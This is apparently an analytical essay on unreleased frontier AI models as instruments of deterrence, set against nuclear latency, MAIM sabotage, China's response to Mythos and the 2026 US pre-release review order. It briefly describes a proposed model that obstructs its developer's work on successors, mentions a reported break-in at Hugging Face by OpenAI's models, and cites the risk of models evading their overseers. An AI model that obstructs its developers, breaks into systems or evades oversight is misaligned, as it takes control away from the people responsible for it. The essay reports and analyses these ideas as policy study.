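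Some Iranian officials now think the country should have gone further. According to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister who was advising the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. Azodi nonetheless thinks Iran will most likely rebuild its latent capacity. Dismantling the programme would mean giving up decades of investment for uncertain foreign guarantees of nuclear fuel, and building a bomb would invite more strikes and an arms race in the Middle East.

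In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, written after both rounds of attacks, Fuhrmann (2026) still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan best placed to benefit from latency. All three can make fissile material, and few people think they are secretly building a bomb. They are also American allies at little risk of a preventive attack, so their safety is weak evidence about whether latency could protect a state at greater risk.

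## Whether an undeployed AI can deter rivals or provoke an attack

In one respect, a finished but undeployed AI model is more like a hidden stockpile of weapons than like nuclear latency, because it already exists. Israel and the United States could attack Iran's nuclear plants before Iran built a weapon. But a company that has finished training a model can put it to a new use the same day, and so could a government that took it over.

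The comparison with latency fits better for models that nobody has trained yet. A country with enough chips, good researchers and a strong undeployed model may be close to building a much stronger one, and a rival that fears the stronger model may try to stop the country from building it. A finished model might therefore deter a rival while the prospect of its successor provokes an attack.

### How held models compare with nuclear latency

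The table compares a threshold state with a country where a developer holds a finished model that is very good at hacking.

| | Threshold state | Country with a held model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to breakout | Weeks to years | Hours or days for a single task, longer for a large operation |
| Visibility to outsiders | Plants are large, and inspectors visit the declared ones | Satellites can see a data centre but not which model runs in it |
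| Ease of copying | Very hard: 11 of the 18 countries that tried to develop uranium centrifuges failed | Easy for anyone who gets hold of the weights |
| How long the advantage lasts | Years or decades | Months |
| Whether use can be hidden | No, since a nuclear explosion is unmistakable | Often, since victims may not notice a break-in or know who did it |
| Whether restraint can be shown | Partly, through inspections or by closing a plant | Hardly, since an idle model looks the same from outside as a busy one |

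The short breakout time removes most of the problem that delay causes for latent states. If an attacker has a 10% chance each month of halting a nuclear programme, a programme that needs a year to build a bomb has a 28% chance of surviving that long, while one that needs three days has a 99% chance. Mythos works about that fast on some tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* describes engineers waking up to a finished exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). The attack on HAWK took 60 hours.

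However, a state with a finished model would still have work to do before it could use the model as a weapon. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which can destroy any city, an exploit works only while the target has the flaw. To shut down another country's power grid, a state would also have to get into the right computers, stay there unnoticed and learn how the grid works, which might take weeks or months even with a strong model.

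The stockpile also loses value quickly, because defenders can find and fix the same flaws once they have an equally strong model. In April 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, citing press reports, put OpenAI about six months behind Anthropic. By contrast, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb, and American bombs were no less destructive afterwards. A country threatened by a hacking model can often repair its software and wait until it has a comparable model, which gives the first model's owner a reason to use its advantage early.

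Governments run nuclear programmes, but private companies hold the strongest AI models, and the US government can't assume it will be able to use them. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that the government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools and that the company was contesting the ban in court. A rival may still fear a company's model as a state weapon, even if the state has no access to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

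### What latent threats would look like with AI

Fuhrmann's three mechanisms all have a counterpart in AI, but they work differently when the model already exists.

In the AI counterpart of deterrence by proliferation, a government could warn that if anyone attacked it, it would give an undeployed model to its armed forces or allies, or publish the weights. The threat is easy to believe because the government could carry it out quickly and easily. But the opponent also has to believe that the government won't spread the model if it isn't attacked. Giving a model to the armed forces leaves few traces, so the opponent may assume it has already happened and see no reason to refrain from attacking. Publishing the weights would be visible, but the opponent could then use them too.

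Deterrence by delayed attack becomes ordinary deterrence because there is hardly any delay. States already hack one another routinely, so a threat to do so is easier to believe than a threat to use a nuclear bomb, but the harm is smaller and much less certain. To convince an opponent, the state would have to show what its model can do, but if it reveals a flaw in the opponent's software, the opponent will fix it. A company can partly avoid this problem by demonstrating the model on something else. For example, the attack on the HAWK signature scheme showed that Mythos could find a serious weakness that expert reviewers had missed. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so revealing the weakness did not give up a usable attack.

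Deterrence by doubt may suit AI best, because an opponent can't easily find out whether a state has a secret model, how strong the model is, or whether the state has already used it to enter the opponent's networks.

A model can also deter by making an attack look futile, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Glasswing partners used Mythos to repair their software, and an attacker who knows this may expect to fail and not try. Such repairs threaten nobody, so they are less likely to provoke a rival. But the developer has to share the model with defenders, so a model that only the developer's staff can use contributes little to this kind of deterrence.

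### China's reaction to Mythos

The Chinese government's response to Mythos is the nearest real case of a state reacting to a rival's undeployed model. In spring 2026, an employee of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's representatives for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. According to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had organised the meeting as an unofficial dialogue of the kind that often prepares for government talks. The request alarmed the White House's National Security Council, and American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

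A request for access doesn't prove hostile intent. Keegan writes in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* that the US Treasury had also scrambled to get Mythos to strengthen its own defences. Chinese banks and ministries also run flawed software, so they had the same reason to want a model that finds the flaws. But the same access would have let China look for flaws in American software, and Anthropic had no reliable way to allow only the defensive use.

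Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that by August Chinese officials were worried that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and that they questioned why Anthropic denied China access even for normal purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that officials were considering a list of countermeasures. The fear had some technical basis, since The Next Web cites an assessment in which the exploits Mythos wrote worked on the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

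The countermeasures included sanctioning American AI companies and adding them to a list of restricted entities. But officials were drafting them for use if Washington acted first. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on foreign developers that stole American intellectual property, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model said to rival the best American ones. China's commerce ministry had replied by threatening "all necessary measures". The countermeasures therefore look more like an attempt to deter American sanctions than a response to Mythos, and China might well have drafted them if Mythos had never existed. They would also have done Anthropic little commercial harm, since the company doesn't operate in China.

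### What the September summit produced

President Trump and President Xi met at the White House in late September. Their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session by November, and a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. The White House described both projects using "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", while China's State Council used "AI", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

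Some people compared the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

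The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment would still allow what Chinese officials feared about Mythos, since a human can order a cyberattack and leave the model to carry it out.

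These arrangements are also poorly suited to held models. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in remarks quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such tests might never take place if a company doesn't plan to release a model. The incident channel could cover a held model, but reporting an incident would reveal that the model exists, so a government has a reason to stay silent about the models its rival knows least about.

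### Why fear is not deterrence

China's officials were afraid of Mythos, but fear alone isn't deterrence. A model deters a state only if it keeps the state from doing something the state would otherwise have done. The deterrent effect is a − b, where a is the chance that the state acts if the model doesn't exist and b is the chance that it acts if the model does. A state can be very frightened while a and b are equal, for instance because it never intended to act.

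No public report identifies an action that China gave up because of Mythos. China asked for access, complained about the refusal, prepared countermeasures and took part in talks. The best possible evidence of restraint is that it had not yet used the countermeasures by August. But Bloomberg's sources said Beijing was cautious because it wanted a friendly atmosphere before the summit, and China was also waiting to see whether Washington would impose sanctions.

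Successful deterrence would be hard to observe. Suppose China had a 2% chance of launching a major cyberattack on the United States in 2026 and Mythos halved that chance. The deterrent effect would be one percentage point, and there would most likely be no attack with or without the model.

The evidence that Mythos influenced diplomacy is somewhat better, since it gave China a specific grievance to raise in the talks. But AI safety had already come up when Trump and Xi met in May, and by September many prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter rules. Bessent pushed for the incident channel in the meetings before the summit. Mythos may have made the talks more urgent, but both governments had other reasons to hold them.

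### Influence by doubt

In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, China gains influence from a secret model. Z.ai trains a model as strong as Mythos, and the government takes the full version for its ministries and armed forces. The public gets a version without the dangerous hacking skills. News of the deal leaks to the press, but outsiders have no proof that the company has built anything extraordinary.

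The rumour changes little at first, but then a wave of cyberattacks begins. China avoids American targets, partly because American defenders have been using Mythos-level models for months, and attacks less prepared countries instead. Hackers break into Paraguay's citizen records, and by early 2027 the frightened government has dropped its recognition of Taiwan. European officials worry about blackmail without knowing who is behind it.

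In this story the rumour gains force from the attacks, because every unexplained break-in looks like evidence of the model. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that China has such a model, and that a wave of attacks is four times as likely if it does. After the attacks, the chance becomes

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%.

Human hackers could have carried out the same attacks, so a state could frighten others with a model it did not have. But the attacks themselves are real, so doubt about the model accounts for only the additional fear of possible further attacks.

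The scenario also contains deterrence by denial. China's secret model enables some attacks, but China spares the United States partly because Mythos, the shared American model, has strengthened American defences.

Four ChinaTalk writers put the chance that China would keep its first Mythos-level model secret at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Outsiders would struggle to check whether China had such a model, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI computing power it has. Satellite images of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily the operator uses them. The researchers might be harder to hide than the computing power. China has few leading AI researchers and they tend to know one another, so colleagues might notice if several disappeared into a government project.

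A state that deters rivals by keeping them uncertain also risks being attacked. Before 2003, Saddam Hussein let others suspect that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction, partly to deter Iran. The United States invaded, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. A state that hints that it has a secret AI model could similarly provoke an attack, even if the model doesn't exist.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

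The best-known argument that AI will provoke attacks concerns models that don't exist yet. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence alone. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

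They argue that if a state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is at risk. If the state keeps control, it could use the AI to overturn the nuclear balance, for example by locating other countries' missile submarines or by building a missile defence that stops retaliation. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to go well.

The next premise is that rivals can stop a state from getting ahead fairly easily. They could secretly degrade a training run through a cyberattack or, if that failed, destroy data centres with missiles. A state that expects such a response won't try to get ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see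 into them.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival had done any harm. That makes MAIM closer to Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi nuclear reactor. It also reverses the usual roles, since other states deter the country that is about to build the powerful technology.

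Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both the Soviet Union and China built the bomb. These cases are good evidence that people consider preventive attacks, but they do little to show that nuclear powers carry them out. The attacks on Iran since 2025 support their argument better, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

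Sabotage is also much less effective against a finished model. If there are 20 copies of the weights and attackers have a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, their chance of destroying them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. They could still limit the model's use by damaging the large data centres needed to run many copies at once. But a rival that wants to prevent the model from existing has to act before training ends, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. This gives the developer a reason to train in secret and announce the model only when it is finished.

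### How likely sabotage is

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM argument into three steps and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier steps hold. The paper uses the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China thinks it would lose almost all its power if America alone had superintelligence | 70% |
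| China's sabotage costs American AI development six months or more | 60% |
| America gives way and avoids a major war | 60% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 25% for the whole argument. If each estimate is ten percentage points too high, the result falls to 15%, and if each is ten points too low, it rises to 39%.

The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging sabotage and the United States does not give way. In that case, AI would provoke an attack without deterring anyone for long. Delaney counts a cyberattack as sabotage if it causes enough delay, so this outcome need not mean nuclear war.

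Delaney thinks China is likely to notice what American companies are doing, since the companies' security probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But even a very capable AI would have difficulty disabling all of a large nuclear arsenal, and a few surviving warheads might be enough to protect China. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

The second step is uncertain because sabotage is risky. If China fired a long-range missile with a conventional warhead at a data centre, for instance, the United States might mistake it for a nuclear attack. China might instead decide to catch up or steal the model. Chinese developers have been only months behind so far, and if that continues, China has little reason to risk a war over any one American model.

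At the last step, American voters would presumably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but leaders may be afraid to look weak. Delaney suggests they could present a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns. OpenAI's pause in September shows that an American developer can stop some work for safety reasons without appearing to give in to China.

### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

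Sabotage can work only if the rival recognises the danger, decides to act and does enough damage before the leader is out of reach. Delaney draws on critics from several research organisations, including RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. One major objection is that no single event marks the point where an AI project becomes intolerable. Unlike a nuclear launch, an AI project can advance gradually as a company adds chips and automates more of its research.

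METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard this point would be to spot. The acceleration it measured began around October 2025, and METR published its result more than a year later, in November 2026. Even with weeks of inside access, its team could not measure the speed-up precisely. A spy agency that stole the documents Anthropic redacted would have the same difficulty interpreting them, and if it waited for clear evidence, it could easily be a year late.

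A vague limit can still deter. Delaney compares such a limit to the rules for aircraft that stray into another country's airspace, where a pilot doesn't know exactly what would draw fire but has a reason to be careful. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show roughly where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. But small cyberattacks may look like ordinary spying or an equipment fault, and a warning can't deter a victim that doesn't recognise it.

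Using an undeployed model internally leaves little outside evidence. Large training runs need large data centres, which satellites can find. But a company may use a finished model to automate its research on chips it already owns, in buildings that also serve ordinary customers. Apollo Research worries most about a model helping to build a stronger one, and this could happen with no visible change.

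RAND's top level of security would shut out the foreign spies that MAIM relies on to see what AI companies are doing, so someone who wants MAIM to work should prefer that the companies not reach it. Delaney sets out this implication without endorsing it. But a spy who can watch a model being trained may also be able to steal it, and theft would give the rival the kind of dangerous model that MAIM is meant to prevent.

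According to Delaney, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in 2025 that MAIM doesn't depend on a close resemblance to nuclear deterrence. That answers the objection that data centres are unlike missiles, but a rival would still have to notice the danger in time. They also claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

### How a leading state could reassure others

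Patell and Guest question that claim. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI made this easy. They call such a policy "restraint" and argue that it serves American interests because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won. The United States followed a similar policy at times during the Cold War, when it designed some of its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

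The United States could make a promise that carries a heavy penalty if broken, or take an action that makes the threat difficult or impossible to carry out. A promise has two problems. A country's present behaviour may not reliably predict how it would act once AI had made it far stronger than any rival, and a penalty that seems heavy now could seem trivial by then. The country's intentions can also change, since voters may elect a new government and power may change the people who hold it.

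A public promise of restraint illustrates the first problem. It restrains an aggressive government only if the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise would exceed what it would gain by using its AI against a rival. If the gain is 100 and the damage is 10, the government will make the promise, wait until it has the AI and then break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so a rival learns almost nothing from it. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

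Reassurance becomes easier if rivals are uncertain, as they probably are. Suppose a rival would start a preventive war only if its expected loss from waiting were above 20, and losing its independence would cost it 100. It thinks there is an 80% chance that decisive AI is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The expected loss is

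0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 32,

so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the last probability from 50% to 30%, the expected loss falls to about 19 and the rival waits. The United States doesn't have to earn complete trust, only enough to bring the risk below the point at which war looks worthwhile. It may also need to keep that trust only for a few years, if the rival expects to catch up.

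The measures Patell and Guest list include diplomacy, procedures for the internal use of AI, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. Delaney describes a strong version of the last idea, in which a model refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and also obstructs anyone who tries to build a successor without this rule. The American government may not want to accept such a strict constraint. A model that interferes with its developer's work on later models would also alarm the developer's safety staff.

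Unseen internal use is a serious obstacle to this plan. Foreign researchers can test whether a released model follows such a rule by asking it for forbidden help, but they can't test a model that only staff use. A company can also run the same weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, so good behaviour by the public version proves little about what a government could do with the other version.

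Verifying that a company is leaving a model unused is harder than verifying that a nuclear plant has shut down. When Belgium closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, any visitor could confirm that it had stopped separating plutonium. A company that promises to leave a model unused would have to account for every copy of the weights and for the work its chips are doing. Even METR, a friendly American evaluator, did not get to finish checking Anthropic's computing power. China would presumably want to check at least as much, and the same access could help it steal the model or find the best place to sabotage the data centre.

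## How unreleased models have changed government policy

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government early access to their most dangerous models. This was a sharp change of course for Trump, who had revoked the previous administration's AI order on his first day in office.

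### From the announcement to a draft order

Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to prepare for Mythos and for similar models that might follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed on television that they had met with the bank CEOs, as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports.

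Vice President JD Vance grew concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos and held a call with technology chief executives (TheWrap, *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*). In early 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety".

The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Even so, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. The White House called the meeting productive and said it would have similar conversations with other AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring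 back Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House brought in companies from various industries later that month to discuss a possible executive action and how best to use Mythos.

By early May officials were working on two plans. One was an executive order on reviewing new models before their release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the order, and that some officials wanted the government to have early access to models without the power to block their release. Under the other plan, the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

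The administration suggested a mandatory review and then backed away from it. E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reports that industry officials learned in the week of the planned signing that the latest draft asked for a voluntary review up to 90 days before release.

### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision largely to a call from David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March. Axios reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to the president (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

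Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Frazier and Rozenshtein take this worry seriously, but think abandoning the order would be worse, because officials would get access to models through back channels on terms they set case by case. They also doubt the government could handle the workload, since companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be examining about six models at a time with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review.

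The White House was divided. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes a dispute over authority in which Bessent complained that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also favoured caution, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing compulsory.

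Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences from the May draft: the review period was 30 days instead of 90, and the secretary of commerce had a formal role. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day review. The text published in May in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* otherwise matches the signed order almost word for word, so Sacks won a shorter review and a 12-day delay.

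### What the order does

Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, but other parts concern developers and their models.

- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
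- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps to choose those partners.
- The Treasury forms a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It coordinates the search for software flaws, checks the flaws that people report and helps to distribute repairs.
- Nothing in the section on models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

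The clearinghouse addresses a problem that strong hacking models create even for defenders. If 50 banks scan the same software, they may all find the same flaw, and someone has to get a single repair to everyone before attackers find the flaw too.

The 30 days count back from the start of restricted access, not from public release. If the order had existed in the spring and Anthropic had used the full period, the government would have received Mythos Preview by 8 March, 30 days before the Glasswing announcement and more than two weeks before the leak.

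But the timetable applies only if the developer plans to share the model with somebody. A company may ask the government to assess any model under development, but nothing prompts it to do so for a model it intends to keep to itself. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, O'Brien urges the NSA to assess internal models too, whatever the company plans to do with them. His colleague Theo Bearman also wants the tests to cover biological and other weapons, and the ability to automate AI research. As written, the order could miss a model that greatly speeds up its developer's research but is mediocre at hacking.

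### How the government has carried it out

OpenAI was the first developer to change a launch at the government's request after the order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the government had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The think tank is liberal and a harsh critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of "de facto licensing" to Semafor. The White House rejects the description, saying in a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that it was not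 conducting oversight of AI models, which would be "government overreach".

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. The White House then declined to publish the framework. Companies saw the final text at a meeting where they could not scan or photograph it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended such meetings.

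According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also limits employees' access, but Axios does not specify whether these are government staff, the developer's staff or both. If they include the developer's staff, the review would briefly interrupt internal use.

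Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to public release. The tests then better reflect the product customers will get, but the government sees each model late. If staff use a model for four months before release and the company submits it for the last 30 days, staff have already used it for three months to help build its successor. The government might never see a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release.

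The final text that companies saw in August had no process for publicly reporting harm that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had shown two weeks earlier why such a process might be useful. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

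### Whether Mythos caused the change

The best evidence that Mythos caused the change is how senior officials behaved. Bessent and Powell warned the banks on the day of the announcement, and Vance became concerned after a briefing on this particular model. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) links the order to worries about systems like Mythos, and Fortune (2026) notes that the White House took up the order after the model's debut. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because journalists in Washington may all be relying on the same few officials.

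There is also a good deal of evidence against giving Mythos all the credit:

- One of the people who told Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* about the Pentagon testing plan said that it was in the works before Mythos.
- The government was already testing models. The Commerce Department's testing centre had continued its evaluations under Trump, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports, and the Biden administration had secured voluntary testing commitments in 2023.
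- By 5 May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios, so another model could soon have caused similar alarm.
- Sacks left his post in late March, which removed an opponent of regulation from the White House just before Mythos appeared.
- Trump was about to visit China amid reports of possible cooperation on AI, as Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026) notes. Voters, including many Republicans, were also turning against the technology.
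- The order doesn't name Mythos or any other model.

The Pentagon plan explains only part of the order, because it covered models that governments use, while the order covers strong models regardless of who uses them. Sacks's departure can't explain much, since he was still able to stop the signing with a phone call. GPT-5.5 is a more serious rival explanation. It came too late to have prompted the April meetings, but it might have prompted similar ones within weeks if Mythos had never existed.

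The contents of the order provide another test. If Mythos mattered, the order should contain features that the other explanations can't easily account for.

| Feature of the order | Explanation without Mythos | How convincing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department | Very |
| Stronger federal computer systems and more cyber staff | Governments do this anyway | Very |
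| Tests that cover only hacking | GPT-5.5 had similar abilities | Fairly |
| Early access for trusted partners, to protect critical infrastructure | Developers often let some customers try models early | Not very, because Glasswing had just done this for the same purpose |
| A clearinghouse led by the Treasury | Bessent was influential and wanted the job | Not very, because his large role in AI policy followed Mythos |

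The Treasury is an odd place for a clearinghouse for software flaws, because CISA and the standards agency NIST normally lead this kind of work. An industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice may reflect Bessent's role after Mythos, when he treated the model as a threat to banks, which are among his department's responsibilities. A general wish to regulate AI, or a deal with China, would not obviously have led the government to create such a clearinghouse in the Treasury.

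Mythos therefore probably determined when the government acted and some of what it did. It is much less likely that Mythos was necessary for any federal review of strong models to happen. Most of its influence came from officials reacting to what they had heard about the model. Anthropic's decision to withhold it may have made the warnings more credible, because the company was giving up sales.

### The cut-off of foreign access

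On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered everyone outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own employees (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

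The government issued the order three days after Fable 5's public release, when only Mythos 5 was still under restricted access, so it was not simply reacting to an unreleased model. Institutions in about 15 countries had eventually received access to Mythos through Glasswing without any such order. The timing suggests that wide access worried the government more than the model's existence did.

The cut-off did not last. By 10 July the government had approved the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 to the public. But foreign customers now know that they could lose an American model overnight. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.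 He expected companies and governments to look at alternatives from other countries.

Japan and South Korea had been among the countries with access to Mythos. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, which would leave it dependent on another company that the US government could restrict in the same way. In South Korea, Sung Kim, the founder of the AI start-up Upstage, said the country should become as self-reliant as possible. He would benefit from such a policy, but the South Korean government was already paying for a competition to develop Korean models.

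The Chinese company Z.ai used the cut-off to advertise its downloadable GLM-5.2, contrasting it with frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in a day, but GLM-5.2 was released at the same time, so the rise can't be attributed to the cut-off alone.

What happens before release also affects US allies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. Before the May signing, an industry source told Axios it was unclear whether a company that had given a model to the US government could still share it with an ally for safety tests. Conner listed this as an open question in October. If companies cannot share these models, Britain would lose access to them before release, when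 its tests are most useful.

### China's possible limits on its own models

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were also considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, the government might order future powerful models to be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use".

The report came less than four weeks after the American cut-off, but the timing alone can't show that one led to the other. Chinese officials had their own reasons. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider points out that the benefits of open models, such as prestige abroad, are spread thinly, while the harm from giving everyone a hacking tool falls on the security services. At a conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi praised openness and said that AI must always remain under human control.

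So far China has not visibly followed through. Kimi K3 came out in July without obvious official scrutiny, and by early December anyone could download its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria, the government does not seem to check new models for cyber or biological dangers, although developers talk to regulators informally and would probably seek approval for anything alarming.

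China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so they don't cover a Chinese lab that only uses a strong model internally.

### Laws that apply before release

American and European laws regulate more of what happens inside AI companies than the June order does, but they also leave most decisions about internal use to the developer.

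California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

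These companies must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because staff may be the only people who know about an unreleased model.

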